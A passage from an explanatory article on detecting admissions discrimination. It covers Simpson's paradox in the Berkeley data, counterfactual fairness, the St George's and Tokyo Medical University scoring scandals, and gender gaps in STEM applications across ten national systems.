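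| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) | 1.84 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, yet their overall rate was 14 points lower than men's because a much smaller share of them applied to the two departments that were easiest to get into. Those two, A and B, together admitted 62% of male applicants and 80% of female applicants, while the other four admitted about 26% of each. But 51% of the men had applied to A or B, compared with only 7% of the women. The men's overall rate was therefore roughly midway between 62% and 26%, at about 45%. The women's was about 30%, close to the 26% rate in the four departments where most of them had applied.

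A comparison that changes or reverses in this way when groups are combined is called Simpson's paradox, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Here, combining the departments accounts for the whole gap. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 555 women would have been admitted, two fewer than were.

### Pooling the comparisons within departments

The overall odds of admission were 1,198 to 1,493 for men and 557 to 1,278 for women, which gives a crude odds ratio of 1.84. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, who worked on cancer statistics, published a way in 1959 to combine odds ratios from separate groups without mixing the groups together. For each department, calculate

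men admitted × women rejected ÷ all applicants

and

men rejected × women admitted ÷ all applicants

then add up each quantity over the departments and divide the first total by the second. In department A the two quantities are 512 × 19 / 933 = 10.4 and 313 × 89 / 933 = 29.9. Over all six departments the totals are 145.8 and 161.1, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is 0.90. Within departments, men's odds of admission were about 10% lower than women's.

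Departments with many applicants of both sexes count for more. Department B contributes only 4.8 and 6.0 because just 25 of its 585 applicants were women. Freedman and colleagues use a simpler method. They average the departments' admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, and get 39% for men and 43% for women.

Both results depend heavily on department A. Without it, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 1.03 and the weighted rates are 33% for both sexes. With it, the ratio is 0.90, which is still within the range of chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.06). So the six departments alone are weak evidence of a preference for women. The significant result that Bickel and colleagues reported came from the full data. A single pooled ratio also describes the departments poorly, because their own ratios run from 0.35 to 1.22.

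Test makers use the same statistic to find exam questions that favor one group among people of equal ability, a pattern called differential item functioning. Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of Educational Testing Service adapted the statistic to testing in the 1980s. Test makers compare people within bands of total score instead of within departments, and the outcome is a right or wrong answer instead of admission or rejection. Suppose that among people who scored 30 points on the whole exam, 75% of men and 60% of women got a question right. The odds of a right answer are 3 for men and 1.5 for women, a ratio of 2. If the other score bands give similar ratios, the pooled ratio will be about 2. Educational Testing Service would count that as a large difference, and reviewers would look at the question's wording and content.

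The method uses the total score to measure ability, so it can identify a question with an unusual gender gap but cannot show that the whole exam is fair. If every question put women at the same disadvantage, their total scores would also be lower, and no question would stand out.

### Whether there was no bias

The usual textbook lesson is that the bias disappears once one looks at departments. Bickel and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion. They thought the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, but that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" into fields that were more crowded and less well funded, where fewer students finished their degrees and job prospects were often worse. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the outcome can still be unfair even if every committee acted fairly. Applicants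 had some say in where they applied, but none in the gender norms they grew up with or in how few women they saw in a profession. (International evidence on women's choice of field comes up with the ten national systems.)

Funding also affected how selective each department was. Science and engineering departments had plenty of research money to support graduate students, as The Refsmmat Report notes, and humanities departments had less. An English department's admissions committee could treat every applicant alike and still reject most of them because of a budget it did not set.

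Equal admission rates within a department do not prove equal treatment either, because the published counts do not include applicants' qualifications. The women who applied to department A may have been stronger candidates than the men, so their higher admission rate (82%, against 62% for men) might reflect no favoritism toward them, or even some bias against them.

Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, adjusted for differences between applicants, using data from the University of North Carolina. In four of their comparisons they found no sign that sex affected admission. Any advantage they found went to the sex with fewer applicants. All six Berkeley departments fit that pattern, although only in department A is the difference too large to attribute to chance. Departments may have favored the sex they had fewer of, or people who applied to a field dominated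 by the other sex may have been unusually well prepared.

Later evidence is thin. Kalhor, Zeraati and Bahrak (2023), in *Diversity dilemmas*, knew of only three earlier studies of gender or nationality bias in graduate admissions, all from before 2000. Their study covers about 14,000 graduate students in computer science at 25 North American universities. They found bias by nationality, but not by gender, in which students joined which professor's research group. They had no data on rejected applicants, so they could not compare selection rates.

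### Two paths from gender to the decision

Causal models separate these questions by drawing an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. At Berkeley, two paths can lead from gender to admission. The direct path exists if a committee treats a woman differently from a man with the same application. The other path goes through the choice of department, because gender influences where people apply and departments admit different shares of their applicants.

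The computer scientist Judea Pearl measures the direct path with an imaginary experiment in which all the women keep their choice of department but put "male" on the form. If nothing else influences both the choice of department and the decision, the table implies that 555 women would have been admitted instead of 557, so the direct effect on women was close to zero. This average combines differences in both directions. Compared with the men's rates, women gained about 22 places in department A and lost about 17 in C and 15 in E. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) that the effect could be exactly zero even if one department favored men and another favored women. The result also depends on who switches. If the men had kept their departments and put "female", 191 more of them would have been admitted, 168 of those in department A.

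In 2017 Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness that covers both paths. A decision is counterfactually fair to a woman if she would have had the same chance of admission had she been a man, with everything that gender influences changed accordingly and everything else about her left as it was. In symbols,

P(D(man) = 1 | woman, x) = P(D(woman) = 1 | woman, x)

where x is what the university knows about her, D(woman) is the decision she faces as a woman, and D(man) is the one she would have faced as a man.

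Berkeley fails this test, because many of the women would have applied to different departments had they been men. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in a case like Berkeley's, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues also gave a path-based version, which compares the woman with a man who applied to the same department. If no hidden factor affects both department choice and the admission decision, this version can be checked by testing whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department. The choice between the two versions depends on whether it is acceptable for gender to affect admission through department choice. Accepting this requires believing that applicants chose freely enough and that departments had not discouraged women from applying.

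Concluding that departments did not directly discriminate also requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal challenged this assumption in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. Suppose that women and men are equally well prepared overall, but only well-prepared women apply to engineering. The department receives applications from 100 women, all of them well prepared, and from 400 men, half of them well prepared. It admits 80% of the well-prepared men and 20% of the other men, so 50% of men get in. It also admits 50% of the women. The equal rates within the department conceal discrimination, because a well-prepared man has an 80% chance of admission and an equally well-prepared woman has a 50% chance.

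Bhadane and colleagues asked what can still be tested if such hidden factors may exist. They use an inequality that Pearl derived in 1995. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants to Berkeley who applied to that department and were admitted, calculate the same share for women, and take the larger of the two. They do the same for rejections and add the two results. If gender affects decisions only through the choice of department, the sum cannot exceed 1.

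Among the six departments the highest sum is 0.32, in department C, so the data are consistent with no direct effect. But the test was very unlikely to give any other result. Even if department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.44, which would also have passed. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that any data that satisfy the inequalities fit some model without direct discrimination. For a department that admitted every man and rejected every woman, such a model would need an implausible hidden factor that made all the male applicants acceptable and none of the female ones. In practice, whether one concludes that Berkeley's committees discriminated depends on how strong a hidden factor one finds believable. Data on applicants' qualifications would help more than another test on the same counts.

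Counterfactual fairness is even more demanding because it concerns individuals. Loftus and colleagues show that two causal models can predict the same result for every possible experiment but differ on what would have happened to a particular person.

### What the case means for European courts

Wachter and colleagues used data from the six departments to try out two tests that European judges have applied, mostly without naming them. Under the first, which the researchers call negative dominance, a gap counts as evidence of discrimination only if the protected group makes up more than half of the people disadvantaged and less than half of those who benefit. Women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, so the Berkeley gap would not count, simply because fewer women than men had applied. This flaw is worse for small minorities, who can seldom be a majority of any group.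 In a company with 100 white and 10 black employees, a rule that harmed all 10 black employees would pass as long as it also harmed at least 10 white ones.

Under the second test, demographic disparity exists whenever a group makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the admitted. Berkeley clearly fails this test, since women were 46% of the rejected and 32% of the admitted. After adjustment for department (conditional demographic parity), women's share is instead about two percentage points higher among the admitted.

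Wachter and colleagues want judges to see both comparisons and decide whether adjusting for department is legitimate. They prefer comparing shares to running significance tests, because a system that makes millions of decisions can produce a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. They also warn against searching through every possible subgroup, since some will look biased by chance.

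### When pooling hides a gap

At Berkeley, pooling departments produced a gap that was mostly absent within them. Pooling can also hide gaps. Suppose one program admits 30% of men and 10% of women, another admits 10% of men and 30% of women, and all four groups of applicants are the same size. The pooled admission rate is 20% for both sexes. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the results from each program, is 1 because the two opposite gaps cancel out.

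*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a Stanford-led study of the recruitment company pymetrics, found a milder case of this among 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, a model trained on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest. The company's researchers had pooled all applications and found no racial gap that broke the four-fifths rule. The new study confirmed this, finding that the models recommended 52.5% of black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

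Examining each position separately revealed gaps. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, black applicants were recommended at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3% and 15%. If everyone applying to these positions had been recommended at the highest group's rate, about 11,500 more applications from black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Grouping the positions by occupation hid the gaps again, except in architecture and engineering, where the ratio for black applicants was 0.65. The gaps occurred even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

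These figures are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Because hundreds of positions were tested, some would fail the test by chance, and correcting for this lowered the share of positions with a gap for black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Comparing every group's rate with the highest group's rate also tends to exaggerate gaps.

The study recommends that auditors check each position separately, whereas the official guidance for New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms allows an audit to pool data from several employers. Checking each degree program separately would often give imprecise results. For example, only 25 women applied to Berkeley's department B, so their 68% admission rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

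## St George's and Tokyo: two medical schools whose scoring marked women down

Berkeley's published counts did not show whether any committee had treated a woman differently from a man with the same application. Investigators could determine this at St George's Hospital Medical School in London and at Tokyo Medical University, because staff at both schools had written a penalty for women into the software that scored applicants.

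### A program built to agree with the selectors

In the 1980s St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of applicants and made offers to roughly 70% of those it interviewed (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *A Blot on the Profession*, editorial in the *British Medical Journal*). Most rejections therefore came at the first stage, when staff read the application forms.

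Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of those readers. He observed his colleagues' choices over several years and adjusted a program until its results resembled theirs, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between readers. The program used school results and whatever else the selectors seemed to consider. The official inquiry, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), said the program "aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors."

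In 1979 the program and the selectors both graded that year's applicants, and their gradings had a correlation of 90–95%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the selectors. By 1982 the program did all the first-round screening.

The application form gave each applicant's sex but not their race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". It deducted 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 points for being a woman. It must have misclassified some people. For example, a black applicant born in London with an English surname would probably have counted as Caucasian. But the selectors had worked from the same forms, so they had presumably guessed race from names and birthplaces too.

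The school judged the program by how well it agreed with past decisions, so leaving out the two penalties could only have reduced that agreement, though not by much. Suppose the panel's gradings had a standard deviation of 15 points, half the applicants were women, who lost 3 points each, and 15% had non-European names and lost 15 points each. A program that copied the panel perfectly except for the two penalties would still have had a correlation of 0.93 with the panel's gradings. If it left out only the penalty for women, the correlation would have been 0.995. A correlation of 90–95% is therefore almost no evidence of whether a program discriminates.

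Franglen worked out the program's rules by hand and deliberately gave women and "non-Caucasian" applicants negative weights, to match the selectors. Writers on AI often present the case instead as one of biased training data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), for instance, describes the school's old admission files as the data the program learned from. Modern software usually does find patterns in past decisions by itself, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, so nobody has to write down a penalty. The underlying problem is the same whenever a program is built to reproduce past decisions, including present-day models trained on past admissions (see the Danish and US cases).

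### Two entries on a screen

The school had several chances to reject or fix the program. The pharmacologist Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer there, recalls in a blog post that a senior committee reviewed the program before adopting it and saw nothing wrong (Collier (2020)). In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, objected that the program discriminated, and a manager told Evans to keep the matter confidential. When an internal review found the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference, according to IEEE Spectrum.

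In November 1986 Collier passed an office where Evans was using the program, and asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man. The score was 19. The same applicant entered as a non-white woman scored 37. Higher scores were worse, so the first version would have received an interview and the second a rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that the inquiry later reported. The program could rescore an applicant in a few seconds with only the sex changed, a comparison that could only be a thought experiment at Berkeley.

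The next day Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination. The Commission published its report on February 25, 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard (1988)).

The Commission found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year might have been denied an interview because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, but equivalent to 12% of the roughly 500 interviews given each year. If those 60 had been interviewed and done as well as other interviewees, about 42 would have received an offer. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives the figure of 60 for non-Caucasian applicants alone.

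The Commission chose not to issue a formal order against the school, which scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. The Commission also recommended that everyone at other schools who used a selection program find out what was in it, since many of the staff at St George's had not known. It said that selectors should be trained on discrimination and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage. It also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare acceptance rates.

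### Why the student body gave no warning

St George's admitted more minority students than most other London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

The 12% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of applicants had non-European names. If 8% did, the school admitted those applicants at about 1.6 times the rate of everyone else, but if 20% did, it admitted them at only 0.55 times that rate. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, because nobody recorded applicants' ethnic origin.

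Some of the people the program marked down also got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many minority applicants evidently had grades good enough for a place, even though the program had made it harder for them to get an interview.

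The national admissions service began recording ethnic origin in 1990. Paul Taylor reported in *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain*, a collection edited by Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks (1993), that universities accepted 53.5% of white and 26.7% of black applicants for that year's entry. Medical schools accepted 58% of white, 38% of Asian and 16% of black applicants. Part of the difference reflected school results and choice of subject, but Taylor found that minority applicants were less likely to get a place even with the same qualifications.

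### Tokyo Medical University

In the summer of 2018, an investigation into whether Tokyo Medical University had bribed a senior official at Japan's education ministry revealed that the university was altering entrance exam scores. The university confirmed this in August. The Japan University Accreditation Association's report on the rigged exams, *東京医科大学の不正入試に係る調査結果について* (2018), then summarized the findings of the university's internal inquiry and of an outside committee.

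The university altered scores in two ways. In the first round, after a computer had ranked the applicants, office staff added points for particular people on the orders of the chairman and president. They did so for 13 applicants in the main 2017 exam. In the second round, a program adjusted everyone's score according to sex and the number of years since leaving school. The admissions committee saw only the adjusted scores. This system had been in place since the 2006 exam.

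For 2018, the internal inquiry gave the following formula for the second-round essay, which was marked out of 100:

adjusted score = 0.8 × essay score + bonus

The bonus was 20 points for men who had left school that year or in the previous two years, and 10 points for men who had left three years earlier. Women got no bonus, and neither did men who had left four or more years earlier. A woman who wrote a perfect essay therefore got 80 points, the same as a man straight from school whose essay scored 75.

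The public radio station WFSU reported that the Tokyo school aimed to cut women's share of new students from nearly 40% in 2010 to about 30%. WFSU placed the adjustment in the first round, but the accreditation body, which drew on both inquiries, places it in the second. According to the South China Morning Post's *Tokyo medical school admits rigging exams to curb women’s enrolment*, the reasoning was that women "would tend to resign" after marrying or giving birth.

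The outside committee's last reports, at the end of December 2018, covered the 2013 to 2016 exams. In those four years, 109 applicants failed despite better results than the lowest-scoring person admitted, and at least 51 had points added to their scores, according to The Boar's *Tokyo Medical University favoured applicants who made large donations* (2019).

The accreditation body, JUAA, missed this when it approved the university in 2017, relying partly on the university's own statement that it selected students properly. JUAA revoked the approval after the scandal and restored it from April 2021, when it judged that the university had reformed its exams and management (*東京医科大学に対する追評価結果*, 2021).

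Twenty-eight women sued the university for a total of about 152 million yen. In September 2022 the Tokyo District Court awarded 27 of them about 18.3 million yen, as reported in Jiji Press' *東京医大に1830万円賠償命令 不正入試「選択の自由侵害」* (2022). The court found that the university had adjusted scores by sex and repeat years from 2006 to 2018 and, by hiding this, had violated the women's freedom to choose where to apply. A woman could therefore win damages without proving that she would otherwise have passed. Each plaintiff who won received 200,000 yen for every exam she had taken, plus her exam fees and travel costs. Four who would or might have passed received a further 1 to 1.5 million yen each. One plaintiff, a doctor who had taken the exam in 2006, asked whether 200,000 yen was enough to excuse discrimination against women. Earlier in 2022 the same court had ordered another medical school, Juntendo,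 to pay about 8 million yen to 13 women.

### The national survey and what happened to pass rates

In August 2018, Japan's education ministry, MEXT, sent a questionnaire to every medical school in the country (MEXT, 2018). It asked, among other things, whether the people who marked exams and decided who passed could see an applicant's sex and age. The ministry said it might follow up with requests for documents and visits.

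The first results showed that medical schools had passed 11.25% of male and 9.55% of female applicants from 2013 to 2018. The selection-rate ratio was 0.85, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. At Tokyo Medical University, about 9% of men and 3% of women had passed in 2018, a ratio of roughly one third. Averaging across schools hid the worst cases, much as pooling the positions had done in the pymetrics study.

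An interim report in October 2018 did not name the schools under suspicion, but one of them, Showa University, had reportedly admitted raising younger applicants' scores, according to Times Higher Education's *More Japanese universities face admissions discrimination claims*. The final report in December covered 81 schools and found improper practices at ten, four of which had disadvantaged women, Rappler reported. Some accounts count nine because the ministry called the tenth case only probably improper. In *私立大学の入学者選抜とその公正*, the legal scholar 清野 questioned the ministry's legal basis for such a finding about private universities, which have considerable freedom in choosing students.

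The schools gave places to people they had wrongly rejected, which left fewer places for 2019 applicants. The ministry therefore let those schools exceed their quotas that year, provided they cut later intakes by the same number within five years (MEXT, *医学部医学科の募集人員減への臨時的な措置について*, 2018).

By 2021 the national gap had closed. That year 13.60% of women and 13.51% of men passed, according to ministry figures reported in *Women perform better than men at Japanese medical schools entrance exams* (やさしく読める英語ニュース, 2022), an article on a language-learning site. Four schools out of 81 are probably too few to explain the whole change. Other schools may have quietly changed how they selected students, or the mix of applicants may have changed.

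At Tokyo Medical University, about 20% of both women and men passed in 2019, the first exam after the biased scoring was exposed. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's was 0.85 in 2022, 1.10 in 2023 and 0.83 in 2024 (MEXT, 2024). The 2024 rates were 7.3% for women and 8.8% for men. With about 3,500 applicants, a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

### What a ratio of pass rates can flag

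The ministry now publishes pass rates by sex for each medical school. The table shows women's pass rate divided by men's at five national universities. The ratios for the 2021 exam are calculated from MEXT (2021), and those for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 exams from three tables released in 2025. The last row combines ten national universities in northern and eastern Japan, including these five.

| University | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
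|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunma | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Hirosaki | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Tokyo | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Tsukuba | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Yamagata | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All ten | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Three or four of the ten universities fell below 0.8 in each of these years, but which ones did so mostly changed from year to year. The University of Tokyo had only 62 to 77 female applicants a year, so a few more or fewer passes would change its ratio substantially. An inspector who relied on a single year's figures would investigate a different set of universities each time. The ten universities' combined ratio was also below 1 in 2021, when the national rates were equal, so the ratio of 0.91 in 2025 is not evidence that the gap has reopened nationally.

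Only Tsukuba was below 0.8 in all four years. Over the four exams, it passed 22% of 888 women and 32% of 1,024 men, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The gap would justify asking how the university calculates its scores, but it does not show that anyone altered them. Men may have done better on the exam papers, or women and men may have applied through different tracks. The ministry's 2018 inquiry did not name Tsukuba among the ten schools with improper practices.

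Figures for the 2026 exam at another national university show how much the admission tracks affect the measured gender gap (Kobe University's *医学部医学科 男女別入試結果・合格率（令和8年度入試）* (2026)). In the general exam, 33.0% of women and 44.5% of men passed, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's was 0.74. In two small tracks, one based on recommendations and the other on a broader assessment, 14 of 16 women and 6 of 24 men passed. Combining all three tracks raises the ratio to 0.99, but for the two small tracks the university counts only people who reached the final round. When the same decisions are measured against everyone who applied, 24% of women and 32% of men passed across all three tracks, and the ratio is 0.74 again.

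Proving discrimination requires evidence of how a school arrived at its scores. At St George's, running the program twice was enough. In Tokyo, investigators found the adjustment in the software and could compare the original scores with the altered ones. Human selectors leave much less evidence. In Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks' collection, John Wrench writes that statistics may show that a group is underrepresented but cannot establish whether selectors' prejudice contributed, and he calls St George's one of the "rare and untypical cases" in which someone could prove it. Software is easier to examine, but someone needs access to it and a reason to look. At Tokyo Medical University, a single office controlled the score data, and the adjustment ran for 12 years before a bribery investigation exposed it.

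Comparing women's and men's pass rates also misses other kinds of discrimination. Of the ten schools the ministry criticized in 2018, it found that four had disadvantaged women. In December 2024 the ministry reported that a university had scored applicants differently by age in an exam for foreign students (MEXT (2024)). The university had also awarded points for how much money applicants had to support themselves, which it should have checked only to see whether they could afford to study in Japan. The ministry had tightened its rules after 2018, but it still had to ask universities to check their own exams and report any problems.

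## Ten national admission systems: separating exam results from choice of field

St George's and Tokyo Medical University wrote a penalty for women into their scoring, but far fewer women than men study engineering or computing even where the scoring rule treats everyone alike. Either fewer women reach the scores these programs require, or fewer of the women who reach them apply. Enrollment figures reflect both factors, so they cannot separate them. *The Global Gender Gap in STEM Applications* (Ahimbisibwe, Altjmed and colleagues, 2025) separates them for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) programs, using admission records from Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Finland, Greece, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and Uganda.

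### What a ranked list reveals

All ten systems use some form of deferred acceptance, under which an applicant loses nothing by listing her favorite program first, even if she will probably miss its cut-off. In the earlier example, Ana missed engineering but still got a seat in economics, her second choice. If economics had given its seats permanently to the people who listed it first, it would have been full, and she would have done better to list it first herself. Applicants' lists in such a system would reflect tactics as much as preferences.

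The guarantee holds fully only when applicants can list as many programs as they like. Greece sets no limit, Taiwan allows 100 programs, China 90, Finland and Uganda six each, and Brazil two. Outside Brazil, fewer than 5% of applicants fill their lists. Brazilian applicants can revise their two choices over several rounds, so they end up naming the programs they like best among those they could plausibly enter.

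Ahimbisibwe and colleagues looked only at each applicant's first choice, and only at people in the top tenth of scores on the compulsory parts of the entrance exam. Top scorers have less reason than others to leave a program off their lists for fear of rejection, so their first choices are better evidence of what they want to study. (Some programs, often in medicine, are out of reach even for many people in the top tenth.)

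### The pipeline gap and the choice gap

The pipeline gap is the female share minus the male share among the top tenth of scorers. In Sweden, women make up almost 66% of this group, a gap of +31 percentage points. In Uganda they make up about 40%, a gap of −19 points. The gap is also negative in Brazil, Chile and Taiwan, and positive in the other five systems.

The choice gap is the share of top-scoring women who rank a STEM program first, minus the same share among top-scoring men. It is negative in all ten systems. In eight of them, top-scoring women are 22 to 28 percentage points less likely than top-scoring men to rank STEM first. The difference is 16 points in Australia and 37 in China. On average, women make up 34% of top-scoring STEM applicants.

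*The STEM Major Gender Gap* (Ahimbisibwe, Altjmed and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the underlying rates. The table leaves out Australia, Taiwan and Uganda, whose figures the researchers later revised.

| System | Women among top scorers | Women ranking STEM first | Men ranking STEM first | Choice gap (points) | Women among top-scoring STEM applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
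| Chile | 41.9% | 21.8% | 46.0% | −24 | 25.5% |
| Brazil | 44.7% | 21.6% | 43.4% | −22 | 28.7% |
| China (Ningxia) | 54.7% | 18.9% | 55.6% | −37 | 29.1% |
| Finland | 51.6% | 22.2% | 48.4% | −26 | 32.9% |
| Spain | 61.1% | 22.8% | 48.5% | −26 | 42.6% |
| Greece | 61.0% | 25.3% | 47.8% | −23 | 45.3% |
| Sweden | 65.6% | 18.5% | 40.8% | −22 | 46.4% |

The last column follows from the three percentages to the left of the choice gap. Write f for the female share of top scorers, a for the share of top-scoring women who rank STEM first, and b for the share of top-scoring men who do. Then

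female share of STEM applicants = f·a / [f·a + (1 − f)·b]

In Sweden, 656 of every 1,000 top scorers are women and 344 are men. Of these, 18.5% of the women (121) and 40.8% of the men (140) rank STEM first, so women make up 121 of the 261 top scorers who rank STEM first, or 46%. In Chile, 419 of every 1,000 top scorers are women and 581 are men. There, 21.8% of the women (91) and 46.0% of the men (267) rank STEM first, so women make up 91 of 358, or about 25%.

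The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of changing only one of the two gaps. If women made up 65.6% of Chile's top scorers, as they do of Sweden's, and choices stayed the same, the female share of top-scoring STEM applicants would rise from 25% to 47%. If Chile's top scorers stayed the same but chose fields as Sweden's do, the share would stay at about 25%. The difference between the two countries therefore comes from exam results. Within each country, however, choice of field matters more. It keeps women below half of these applicants in Sweden, and in Chile it lowers their share more than exam results do. If women and men ranked STEM first equally often, women would be 66% of top-scoring STEM applicants in Sweden and 42% in Chile. If choices in Chile stayed the same, women would have to be 68% of top scorers to make up half of these applicants. Reserving places for women, as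 some Chilean programs do, directly helps only those who apply.

### How constant the choice gap is

Ahimbisibwe and colleagues stress that the choice gap is similar in countries as different as Sweden and Uganda. They argue that the gap should be wider in Uganda if the main cause were discrimination at work, the cost of having children or gender norms. They conclude that "deeper structural forces" operate everywhere.

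That similarity depends partly on measuring the gap in percentage points. The number of women per man among STEM applicants is

f / (1 − f) × a / b

so the balance of applicants depends on the ratio of the two STEM rates and not on the difference between them. In the table, this ratio runs from 0.34 in China to 0.53 in Greece. It can also be estimated for two of the missing systems. In Uganda, women are 40.4% of top scorers and just under 30% of top-scoring STEM applicants, which implies a ratio of about 0.6. In Taiwan, they are 18.7% of those applicants and less than half of top scorers, so the ratio is at most about a third.

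By this measure, the gap is narrower in Uganda than in Sweden, where the ratio is 0.45. Top-scoring Ugandans of both sexes are unusually likely to choose STEM. The published figures imply that at least a third of the women rank it first, compared with 18.5% in Sweden. This makes it harder still to attribute the gap to a country's overall inequality between women and men, but it also weakens the case that a single force acts equally strongly in every country.

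The August 2025 version of *Pipeline vs. Choice* (Ahimbisibwe, Altjmed and colleagues, 2025) compares both gaps with the World Economic Forum's index of gender parity. An increase of one standard deviation in the index is associated with a pipeline gap 3.9 points more favorable to women and a choice gap 1.8 points smaller. Without China, the association with the choice gap shrinks to less than a third. However, ten data points are too few to rule out an influence of gender norms. The index covers education, work, politics and health, and a country can do well on all four even if its teenagers think of engineering as a job for men.

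The pipeline gap has a different weakness because it ignores how many women apply. Women are 44% of applicants in Uganda, so even if they did exactly as well as men, the pipeline gap would be −12 points. Most of Uganda's gap of −19 therefore arises before the exam. In Chile, women are 56% of applicants but 42% of top scorers. If exam takers had the same gender split as applicants, a Chilean woman was 0.56 times as likely as a Chilean man to reach the top tenth, and a Ugandan woman was 0.87 times as likely as a Ugandan man. Chile therefore has the smaller pipeline gap but the larger difference in exam results. Part of that difference may come from the exam's format, since some women do worse under pressure (see Spain's 2010 reform).

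The records also differ in period and coverage. Taiwan's are from 1996 to 2003 and Finland's from 2016 to 2020, so comparing the two countries also means comparing different generations of applicants. The Australian data cover only the state of Victoria, and the Chinese data only Ningxia, a poor region with about 60,000 of the country's more than 10 million yearly applicants.

Ahimbisibwe and colleagues describe other differences between the systems in an appendix to the 2024 version. Finns and most Swedes submit their lists before they know their final school grades, so the lists partly reflect guesses about their chances. Sweden's entrance exam is voluntary, so the people who take it may not be typical. In Taiwan's form of deferred acceptance, programs make offers to applicants instead of the other way around, and applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. These differences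 are unlikely to explain a 25-point gap that appears in all kinds of systems, but they could easily explain differences of a few points between countries.

### What counts as STEM

In the ten-system study, STEM covers engineering and manufacturing, information technology, and natural sciences and mathematics, while medicine falls under health. A top-scoring woman who chooses medicine over physics therefore adds to the choice gap, even though medicine is also a scientific subject and is often harder to get into.

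Counting medicine as STEM could greatly change the measured choice gap. If 22% of top-scoring women rank other STEM fields first and 35% rank medicine first, compared with 46% and 20% of top-scoring men, the gap is 24 percentage points without medicine and 9 with it. (The medicine figures are invented.) Excluding medicine makes sense for someone worried about the supply of engineers, but including it suits the question of whether able women avoid science, and would probably show a much smaller gap.

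In Taiwan, STEM also combines fields with very different gender gaps. In *Unpacking the STEM Gender Gap*, Fillmore, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied about 600,000 university applicants from 2011 to 2018. They treat medicine and nursing as a separate group and divide STEM into math-intensive fields (physical sciences, mathematics and statistics, engineering, and computer science) and other fields (life sciences, architecture, agriculture and natural resources). Among applicants who enrolled in any program, 13% of women and 42% of men entered a math-intensive program, while 9% of women and 11% of men entered another STEM program. Math-intensive fields therefore account for nearly all of Taiwan's STEM gap.

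Differences in definitions could explain some or all of the apparent rise in women's share of STEM across studies in Taiwan. Each figure describes a different group of people. Women were 19% of top-scoring STEM applicants between 1996 and 2003, 27% of people entering STEM programs between 2011 and 2018, and just over a third of STEM students at National Taiwan University in 2023. *Evaluation Criteria and Women's Attainment of Elite STEM Education* (Yu and Su, 2025), the source of the last figure, counts medicine, public health and agriculture as STEM.

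### What lies behind a choice

Fillmore and colleagues agree with the ten-system study that applications matter most. Among those who enrolled, men were 31 percentage points more likely than women to enter a STEM program. The gap was 3 points among people who had applied to the same number of STEM programs, but 16 points among people with the same exam scores. Applicants could choose up to six programs in the main round. About 68% of men and 38% of women applied to at least one STEM program, and 23% of men and 5% of women used all six choices on STEM.

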